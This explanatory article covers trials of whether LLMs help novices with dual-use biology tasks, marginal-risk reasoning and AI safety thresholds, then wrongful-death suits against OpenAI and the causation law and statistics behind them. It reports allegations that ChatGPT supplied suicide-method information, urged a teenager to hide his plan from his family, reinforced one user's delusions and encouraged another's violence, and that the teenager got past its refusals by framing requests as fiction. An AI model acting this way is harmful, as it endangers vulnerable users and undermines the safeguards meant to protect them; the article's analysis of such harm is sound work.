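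The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do, not how much help people would get with the companies' safeguards in place. The second group had search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked every LLM they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Few people outside a trial now use an internet without AI, so the choice of comparison matters here too.

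The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

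The 95 percent interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from LLMs cutting success by three quarters to more than doubling it. The cell-growing result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but that comparison is weaker because people decided how often to attend after random assignment.

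The LLM group succeeded more often at four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant in the full sample. It also grew cells about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the effect was positive. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

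Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 LLMs did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures, but may have helped modestly. They warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without LLMs and 40.4 percent with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting such a doubling. Detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would take about 320 people in each group, according to the sample size formula used above for suicide trials. That is four times as many as the trial had.

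Participants' opinions were a poor substitute for comparing the two groups' results. Between weeks two and eight, people with LLMs became less convinced that the LLMs were helping, while people without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM.

### A larger effect at the computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 57 participants answered biology questions and did programming tasks, and had up to 13 hours for some of them.

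The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly 3.4 times, which is still a large effect. On three of the four tests with results from experts, novices with LLMs outscored experts who had only the internet. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, which suggests that novices were not getting the most out of them.

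The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without a science background took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between tasks with and without LLMs, so the order was not random. Some participants already had experience testing language models, and a few found some of the questions posted online.

One exception shows that the measured benefit of LLMs depends on what the comparison group is given. In a long virology exercise, the researchers gave everyone the published paper it relied on. The group without LLMs scored 0.58 and the group with them scored 0.53, not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper removed the need to search for it, which may be where LLMs would have helped most.

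### How both results can hold

Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models do not explain the difference. To complete a laboratory procedure, a person has to get every step right, and answering a question correctly is only one step.

Suppose 40 percent of novices plan an experiment correctly without an LLM and 60 percent do so with one. If 15 percent of those with a correct plan carry it out successfully, with or without an LLM, overall success rises from 6 to 9 percent. A computer-based test would measure the 20-point gain in planning, but a laboratory trial with 153 people would usually fail to detect the 3-point gain in overall success.

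*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice contributed to failure in the laboratory, alongside the more obvious explanation, a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and can't easily write down. For one core task, participants had to choose materials before starting the hands-on work. According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested a 21 percent success rate in the hands-on work.

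Rodriguez and colleagues then read the participants' notebooks. Many had requested several materials and used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 percent) did. The other 31 might not have done as well even with the right plan, since people who plan correctly may also be better at laboratory work. Still, some failures that looked like clumsiness were errors that a better model could have prevented.

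In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that novices can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial offers some support for the first claim, because more than half of the people without LLMs grew cells, far more than the researchers had expected. But very few participants completed the full set of core tasks, which suggests that learning individual techniques is not enough.

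### Risk beyond what already exists

Some researchers think that a model's abilities matter less than what it adds to the tools people already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this argument about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. They define marginal risk as the additional risk of misuse compared with closed models, or with earlier technology such as web search. To assess it, they propose six steps:

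1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defenses could counter the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen may add little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. They also showed that the marginal risk depends on the threat. In 2024, they judged it low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images, because open models let people with no expertise make images of a specific person,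 and existing defenses could do little to stop them.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

The comparison also changes as models spread. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the marginal risk of a new open model as "Limited" for biological weapons and three other threats, meaning that the model did not materially expand those threats compared with similar open models. But once a model is released, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 10 percent over the one before, every developer could call its own contribution small, but together the models would multiply the chance by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

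The same problem arises with just two models. Suppose two equally capable open models would each raise the chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, and using both gives no further gain. Removing either one would change nothing, so each model's marginal contribution is zero, although together they triple the chance. A company deciding whether to release the second model can correctly say that holding it back would not reduce the risk. A regulator writing rules for both companies should compare the world with both models to the world with neither.

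A comparison on release day can also miss later changes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users can weaken an open model's safety protections by training it further. It recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new measurement of the difference.

### From uplift to expected harm

A small gain in ability can still matter a great deal if success would be catastrophic. If a chatbot changes neither how many people attempt an attack nor how much damage a successful one does, then

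added harm = number who try × (chance of success with the chatbot − chance without it) × damage per success

This is an expected value, an average over many possible years. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 people a year try to cause an outbreak, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without a chatbot, and that a success would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll without chatbots is 10 × 0.0001 × 100,000 = 100 deaths a year. Only the chatbot's effect differs between rows of the table. The first three rows use the trial's estimate for the core tasks and the two ends of its interval.

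| Effect on the chance of success | Expected deaths a year | Change from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.69 (low end of the trial's interval) | 69 | −31 |
| × 1.32 (the trial's estimate) | 132 | +32 |
| × 2.35 (high end) | 235 | +135 |
| × 5 (hypothetical) | 500 | +400 |

We therefore can't tell from the trial whether chatbots would increase or reduce the expected toll in this example. Waiting to see what happens would not help much either, because the chance of a decade without any successful attack would be 99.0 percent with no chatbots and 97.7 percent if chatbots multiplied the chance of success by 2.35.

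The other factors are at least as uncertain. If 100 people tried each year instead of 10, every death figure in the table would be ten times as large. A chatbot could also change how many people try, for example by making an attack seem feasible, or by refusing to help and alerting the company. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for biology research that raised concerns about misuse. A count like this includes only what one company noticed, and it does not measure how many of the people meant harm.

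Forecasters have tried to link the trial's results to real risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 27 percent of the LLM group to complete the core tasks, five times the true figure. Respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3 percent before they saw the results to 0.2 percent after.

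The researchers then asked the experts about a hypothetical repeat in which 25 percent of people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If all of the risk had depended on novices' success rate, a fivefold gain would have raised it to 1.5 percent. The smaller rise would fit if about a third of the risk came from novices and the rest from sources that this uplift would not affect, such as accidents in professional laboratories. These estimates are opinions about an event without close precedent, so they show what the experts assume but do not measure the risk.

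### Uplift as a threshold for safeguards

AI companies have included uplift in their safety policies. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy required stronger safeguards for models that crossed this threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. It published a third version of the policy in February 2026, which it said was partly meant to make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026).

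These thresholds have affected real products. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Earlier uplift trials often had only 8 to 10 participants. A company that waited for conclusive evidence from trials that small might never act, even if the danger were real.

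"Significantly help" doesn't specify how much uplift is too much, and neither does a test of statistical significance. A company could find no significant uplift simply by running a small trial. A safer approach would be to set a limit on uplift in advance and check whether the whole interval falls below it. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate has an upper limit of 2.62, so it would satisfy a rule against tripling a novice's chance of success at a typical task, but not a rule against doubling it.

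Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to build. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still reliable. This would work only for releases that a company can reverse or restrict, which excludes open models because nobody can recall them after people download them. The trial cost $1.9 million, but adding another model to such a trial would be fairly cheap.

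### Newer models

The trial tested models that are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues compared them with 2026 models and found that the newer ones no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions better. These improvements make greater uplift plausible, but only a new trial could show whether novices would follow the better advice successfully.

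Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more recent trial, in which PhD-level biologists planned work related to catastrophic biological scenarios but did not carry it out in a laboratory. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully workable. Experts already have many of the practical skills that novices lack, so better plans may help them more. But there are far fewer experts than novices, and the trial does not show how many experts would ever attempt an attack.

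After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with LLMs to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. Researchers would need about 650 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 6.6 and 11 percent.

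## Raine v. OpenAI and the cause of a single death

A court hearing a wrongful-death suit has to decide what caused one person's death, whereas experiments and population statistics compare groups. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the best-known suit of this kind against a chatbot company, OpenAI, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four months after their son Adam died. The details below are the two sides' allegations, not a court's findings.

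### What the parents allege

In the *First Amended Complaint*, written by their law firm, Edelson PC, the parents allege that Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it about anxiety and loneliness. In December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. From January, they say, ChatGPT gave him information about methods, sometimes alongside crisis resources. By their account, Raine survived four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4, 2025, and died on April 11, hours after ChatGPT answered technical questions about his preparations.

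Some of the allegations most relevant to causation concern Raine's contact with other people. On March 27, he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to and called it "wise" to avoid opening up to his mother for now. Without these alleged replies, a relative might have found the evidence that week and gotten him help.

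The parents also say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 percent confidence, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did. This comparison is hard to interpret because chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users, and a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

The parents blame changes in OpenAI's rules. According to the complaint, the company's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, OpenAI instead told it to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation, and in February 2025 removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Raine's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. This is a before-and-after comparison of one person, and worsening depression could have produced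 the same rise. OpenAI may also have changed ChatGPT's behavior before or after it published the new rules.

The parents' two main theories use different comparators:

| Claim | Proposed alternative | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT refuses to discuss suicide and ends the conversation, as it refuses requests for copyrighted text | Raine would have survived with the modified chatbot |
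| Failure to warn | OpenAI warns families about dependence and unreliable safeguards | His parents would have acted on the warning, and he would have survived as a result |

The parents bring each claim in two forms, one of which also requires proof that OpenAI was careless. None of the claims requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without a chatbot.

The design claim partly depends on whether software could have detected the danger. The parents say OpenAI's software gave the last photograph Raine uploaded a 0 percent score for self-harm risk. An automatic stop that relied on that score would have failed on the final night. But a stop triggered by any of the 23 messages that the software flagged for self-harm with high confidence could have ended a conversation before then.

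### OpenAI's answer

In its answer of November 25, 2025, OpenAI told the court that Raine's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he also wrote of repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted and being ignored. The parents quote a message in which Raine said he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so the two sides agree on part of this history.

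OpenAI also blamed Raine's "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to his distress, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else". Even if other people did fail him, ChatGPT could still have been a cause, because a death can have several causes. To show that ChatGPT was not one of them, OpenAI would need evidence that Raine would have died without it.

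The 100 referrals show what ChatGPT wrote but not what effect it had. The parents themselves say it suggested medical attention after two of the attempts, which may have been useful advice. A jury would need to see where the referrals came in the conversations, because a referral followed by silence on the subject could have a different effect from one followed by the information he had asked for. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

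### The coordinated cases

In February 2026, a California judge coordinated *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI as proceeding No. 5431 (Murphy, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). There were twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge decide questions the suits share, but each family still has to prove what caused its own loss.

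By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, families can use strict liability without proving carelessness, but they would have to prove causation either way. A limited search found no ruling on causation in the coordinated cases.

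One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. The suit alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted and that Habib began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March. No history like Raine's years of suicidal thoughts has been reported for Habib, so there are fewer rival explanations, though a teenager can hide distress. OpenAI had also retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT by then, so Habib's family could not simply cite its successors as the safer alternative.

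Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state can generally prove that a company misled the public without proving what caused any particular death.

### But-for cause and the substantial-factor test

Conduct is a but-for cause of a death if the person would have survived without it. In potential-outcomes notation, this means Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, where Y(0) is now the outcome under the alternative the plaintiff proposes. The plaintiff has to convince a civil jury that this is more likely than not.

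California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims to depend on causation. He cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a boy who drowned, in which the state's supreme court adopted this test. The standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause.

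The substantial-factor test is usually no easier to satisfy than the but-for test, because the jury instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The main exception is for independent causes that operate together when each alone would have been enough to cause the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, both count as causes.

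The exception does not cover a backup cause that never took effect. If, without ChatGPT, Raine would have found the same information on a website and died on the same night, the website would be only a backup, so the information from ChatGPT would fail the test. The parents have a stronger case if they rely on replies he would not have found on a website, such as the advice to keep his plan from his family.

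The standard of proof is also all or nothing. Ayanian cites *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a California case about a death from cancer. The appeals court held that a family cannot recover damages for medical negligence if the patient would probably have died even with proper care. Suppose 100 people died, and a safer chatbot would have had a 40 percent chance of saving each of them. The company would have caused about 40 of the deaths but would pay for none. If the chance were 60 percent, it would have caused about 60 but would pay for all 100.

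### When a suicide or a crime breaks the chain

A court can accept that the person would have survived without the defendant's conduct and still reject liability if it decides that a later act was a "superseding cause" that broke the chain of causation. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because the person had chosen it.

In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide if the conduct was a substantial factor in it. If the defendant was only negligent, the suicide breaks the chain of causation unless the negligence produced a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse. Evidence that Raine planned his death could therefore help OpenAI against the negligence claims. His parents could answer that a depressed 16-year-old can plan a suicide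 without being able to control the impulse.

Suicide also does not break the chain of causation when the defendant had a duty to prevent it, as a psychiatric hospital does for its patients. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend this duty to pastors who had counseled a suicidal 24-year-old. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot has even less of a duty than a pastor. The Raines could respond that nobody accused the pastors of explaining suicide methods.

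Courts also consider whether a death was foreseeable. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old sued over an Ozzy Osbourne record he had listened to before his suicide. A California appeals court rejected the claim, partly on free-speech grounds and partly because the suicide was not a foreseeable result of the music. Suicide was arguably easier to foresee in *Raine* because ChatGPT, unlike a record, was allegedly replying to a boy who had told it about his suicide attempts.

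A deliberate crime by someone else can also break the chain of causation, unless the foreseeable risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock may be liable for an intruder's assault.

### When the user harms someone else

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. The executor of his mother's estate sued in state court, in one of the coordinated cases, and his own estate sued in federal court. Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on April 13, 2026, that the state suit did not justify dismissing the federal one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling addressed how far the two suits overlap and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. Daily Journal's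 *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg pointed to differences in the alleged harms, which include violence against another person as well as suicide.

Both estates' cases raise the factual question of whether Soelberg would have become violent if ChatGPT had replied differently, but their legal questions differ. In the mother's case, his act was a crime by a third party, and OpenAI cannot accuse her of ignoring ChatGPT's warnings to him. In his own estate's case, the court has to consider whether his acts broke the causal chain between the chatbot and his death. Severe delusions would make those acts look less like free choices. They would also raise the question of whether he was already ill when he began confiding in ChatGPT.

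In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known about his plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. A court could accept both arguments and dismiss the suit without deciding whether the attack would have happened anyway.

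The right comparison in such a case depends on what the chatbot did. If the attacker had already decided to attack and only used ChatGPT to look up facts, we should compare it with a search engine, as in the laboratory trial of uplift. If it encouraged him to attack, we should compare it with a chatbot that tried to dissuade him or alerted someone.

### Evidence about what would have happened

The evidence that a chatbot's reply affected someone is stronger if the person changes course soon after it. By the parents' account, Raine had talked about ending his life when the school year began, and ChatGPT's last replies mentioned August 1. He died on April 11. Something may have led him to act sooner, possibly the final conversation. But suicidal plans often change, so the August date is weak evidence that he would otherwise have waited. If he would have waited, courts would generally count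 the earlier death as harm, and his family would have had almost four more months to find out and help.

His use of ChatGPT shortly before he died is, alone, much weaker evidence. His parents say he averaged 3.7 hours a day on it by March, and a person who uses a chatbot that much will have used it within a day of almost anything that happens to them.

The four alleged attempts all came after ChatGPT began discussing methods, which fits the parents' account. But in a message on March 10, before the first alleged attempt, Raine wrote that he had often made preparations without following through. If he first made such preparations before September 2024, that would be evidence that his illness was already severe. Medical records, school records and earlier web searches could help establish when the preparations began.

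Most people who attempt suicide survive, but this does not show that Raine would probably have survived without ChatGPT. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014) pooled studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves and estimated that 1.6 percent died by suicide within a year. Suppose that 16 in every 1,000 such people die within a year without a chatbot, and 20 in every 1,000 with one. Each person would have a 98.4 percent chance of surviving the year without the chatbot, yet as many as 16 of the 20 who died with one might have died anyway. Because Raine is known to have died, the court's question concerns people like those 20, not all 1,000.

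Raine's search history could also help show whether he would have found the same information elsewhere. OpenAI says he tried to get around ChatGPT's safeguards, which suggests he was somewhat determined to find it. According to the complaint, he did this by claiming to be writing about a character, shortly after ChatGPT offered to help if he was asking for fiction. If so, the workaround is weaker evidence that he would have kept looking after a firm refusal.

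Experts can combine such evidence in a psychological autopsy. They interview relatives, friends and doctors, and read the dead person's records, to reconstruct that person's state of mind before death. The method began as a way to help coroners decide whether an unclear death was a suicide. Researchers later used it to study risk factors by comparing people who had died by suicide with similar people who had not. In a 2003 review of such studies, Cavanagh and colleagues found a mental disorder in a median of 90 percent of those who had died by suicide and 27 percent of the comparison group.

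Psychological autopsy is less reliable for explaining one death. Hjelmeland and colleagues argued in 2012 that it cannot produce valid psychiatric diagnoses, because interviewers ask bereaved people about symptoms that only the dead person could have described. The relatives also know how the person died, and in a lawsuit they may have a financial stake in the conclusion. A chat log helps with the first problem, since it contains the person's own words from the time. But even experts who agreed about Raine's state of mind would have to guess what he would have done if the chatbot had replied differently.

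Courts have sometimes accepted this kind of evidence anyway. In *Jackson v. State* (1989), a psychiatrist who had conducted a psychological autopsy of a 17-year-old girl testified that her mother's treatment of her contributed substantially to her suicide. A Florida appeals court upheld the mother's conviction for child abuse.

### Bounds on the probability of causation

Suppose a court had much better statistics than any that exist, from a study with no confounding. As in the earlier example, 150 of every million users die by suicide in a year, and 120 would have died without the chatbot. If we know nothing else about one of those 150 people, what is the probability that the chatbot caused their death?

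Among a million users, let a be the number who would die either way, c the number who die only with the chatbot, and p the number whom it saves. The study gives us two equations:

a + c = 150

a + p = 120

Subtracting the second from the first gives c = 30 + p. The probability of causation is the share of the 150 deaths that the chatbot caused:

probability of causation = c / 150 = (30 + p) / 150

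The chatbot could save anywhere from 0 to all 120 of the people who would otherwise have died, so the probability lies between 30 / 150 = 20 percent and 150 / 150 = 100 percent.

| Deaths prevented (p) | Deaths caused (c) | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20% |
| 20 | 50 | 33% |
| 45 | 75 | 50% |
| 120 | 150 | 100% |

The last row fits the data as well as the first. It is hard to believe, though, because the chatbot would have to save everyone who would otherwise have died and cause the deaths of 150 other people.

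In *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the general limits. If p₁ is the death rate with the exposure and p₀ the rate without it, and there is no confounding, then

max[0, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁] ≤ probability of causation ≤ min[1, (1 − p₀) / p₁]

They also showed that these are the tightest limits such data allow. The upper limit is below 100 percent only if the death rate with the exposure is higher than the survival rate without it. Suicide is far too rare for that, so these statistics can never rule out that a chatbot caused a particular suicide. The statistics can establish causation on the balance of probabilities only if the lower limit exceeds 50 percent, which requires the chatbot to more than double the risk.

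In the table, for any given pair of death rates, each additional life the chatbot saved implies an additional death it caused. If it saved more than 45 people in every million, it would more likely than not have caused any given death among its users. OpenAI could use evidence of lives saved to defend ChatGPT's value to the public, but the same evidence could help a family prove causation.

### Why a larger study would not help

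In a study with a million people in each group, chance would leave the lower limit on the probability of causation anywhere from 0 to 37 percent. With a billion in each group, we would know that the lower limit was very close to 20 percent, but the upper limit would still be 100 percent. We would still have two equations and three unknowns, because we can't observe what would have happened to each person in the other group.

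We can narrow the range by assuming that the chatbot never prevents a suicide. Then p = 0 and the probability is exactly 20 percent. This assumption, called monotonicity, is reasonable for a poison but not for a chatbot that sometimes persuades people to call a crisis line. If we could be confident in the weaker assumption that the chatbot saves at most 10 people per million, the probability would be between 20 and 27 percent.

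Personal details can raise or lower the limits. Dawid and his co-authors showed that the range can become narrower when researchers also measure people's characteristics, or the steps between exposure and outcome. Suppose we divide the million users by whether they had attempted suicide before they first used the chatbot:

| Earlier attempt | Users | Deaths with chatbot | Deaths expected without it | Lower limit |
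|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50,000 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| No | 950,000 | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 150 | 120 | 20% |

In this invented example, the family of a user with no earlier attempt could show causation on the balance of probabilities, but the statistics would not help the family of a user who had made one. If instead all 30 extra deaths were among people with an earlier attempt, the lower limit for that group would be 30 / 130, or 23 percent, and the limit for everyone else would be 0. Without data on how the extra deaths divide between the two groups, we can't tell whether a history like Raine's makes it more or less likely that ChatGPT caused the death.

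Combining observational data with a randomized trial can help even more. Tian and Pearl imagine a drug that 1,000 people chose to take and another 1,000 chose not to. Two of the users died, as did 28 of the non-users. A randomized trial in the same population finds that 14 in 1,000 people die without the drug, so we would expect 28 deaths among all 2,000 people if nobody had taken it. The non-users already account for all 28, so none of the users would have died without the drug. The drug must therefore have caused both deaths among its users, even though they died at a much lower rate than non-users. For chatbots, this method would require a randomized trial large enough to measure suicide rates.

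The remaining option is to use evidence from the person's own life. Suppose we start with the 20 percent figure, so the odds that the chatbot caused the death are 1 to 4. Investigators then find that the person had canceled a doctor's appointment on the chatbot's advice. If this finding is six times as likely when the chatbot caused the death as when it did not, the odds become 6 to 4, or a probability of 60 percent. The number six is a judgment. To measure it, researchers would need a set of deaths that they already knew chatbots had caused.

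### Vulnerability and hindsight

The parents' best argument is that a person's vulnerability does not excuse someone who makes things worse. Under a long-standing rule, a driver who hits a person with brittle bones is liable for the broken bones, even if a healthier person would have had only bruises. Raine would have had his earlier suicidal thoughts with or without ChatGPT, so they alone cannot show that he would have died anyway. By his own account, he had lived with them for about five years, so his parents can reasonably ask what changed in the last seven months of his life.

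But the rule about brittle bones applies only after the plaintiff has shown that the driver hit someone, so the Raines would still have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the death. Other changes could also explain Raine's death, since suicide becomes much more common during the teenage years and he had told ChatGPT that his grandmother and his dog had recently died.

OpenAI's best argument is that someone who already knows the outcome can find an apparent cause in any long record. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* notes that, according to one review, about half the people who die by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. If psychiatrists often cannot foresee the suicide of a patient they know, we should be wary of lawyers who are sure what caused one. Suppose a user's log contains 10,000 replies, and 1 in 200 would look harmful to someone who knew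 that the user had died. A plaintiff's lawyer could find 50 such replies even if none had any effect, and the company's lawyer could choose 100 helpful ones in the same way.

Still, people can sometimes explain an event that nobody predicted. Plane crash investigators often find the cause by testing parts and running simulations, but nobody can rerun a person's last week. Even Techdirt accepts that some chatbot replies could make a crisis worse.

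A court could test how much hindsight affects its experts. It could give them chat logs from users with similar histories, most of whom survived, without the last week of messages or any information about who died. If the experts could not pick out the users who died, the court should give little weight to their confident reading of a single log whose ending they already knew. If they could, that would show that the logs contain signs of danger, but the danger might have come from the user's illness rather than the chatbot's replies.

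## The social media trials and proof of psychological harm

No chatbot case appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. The closest precedents are lawsuits that accuse Instagram, YouTube and other social media platforms of harming young people's mental health. In these cases, courts have had to decide whether a digital product's design caused psychological harm, and what evidence a jury may consider on that question.

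### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the first case to reach a jury, known in court papers as K.G.M., was 20 at the time of the trial. She said social media addiction had contributed to her anxiety and depression, and she blamed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for publishing what other people post, so K.G.M. had to show that the features, and not just the posts and videos, had harmed her. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that a jury should decide whether they had. K.G.M. had testified that the features harmed her, and Kara Bagot, a child psychiatrist, had concluded that such features could cause such harm. The companies could still argue that the content had caused the harm.

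K.G.M. also claimed that the companies should have warned families. Her mother testified that if she had known of the dangers, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". Her testimony is direct evidence about what she would have done if warned, but she gave it after the harm and in support of her daughter's lawsuit. It also can't show whether K.G.M. would have become depressed without a phone.

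The jury ruled for K.G.M. on March 25, 2026, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*. According to Newsday, it found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It also found that both had failed to give adequate warnings. Good Morning America reported that ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and two sided with the companies.

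The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta and 30 percent from YouTube. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube's owner, Google, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The 70 percent is Meta's share of the responsibility, not the probability that Instagram harmed K.G.M. The verdict doesn't show which features the jurors thought mattered, or how ill they thought she would have been without them.

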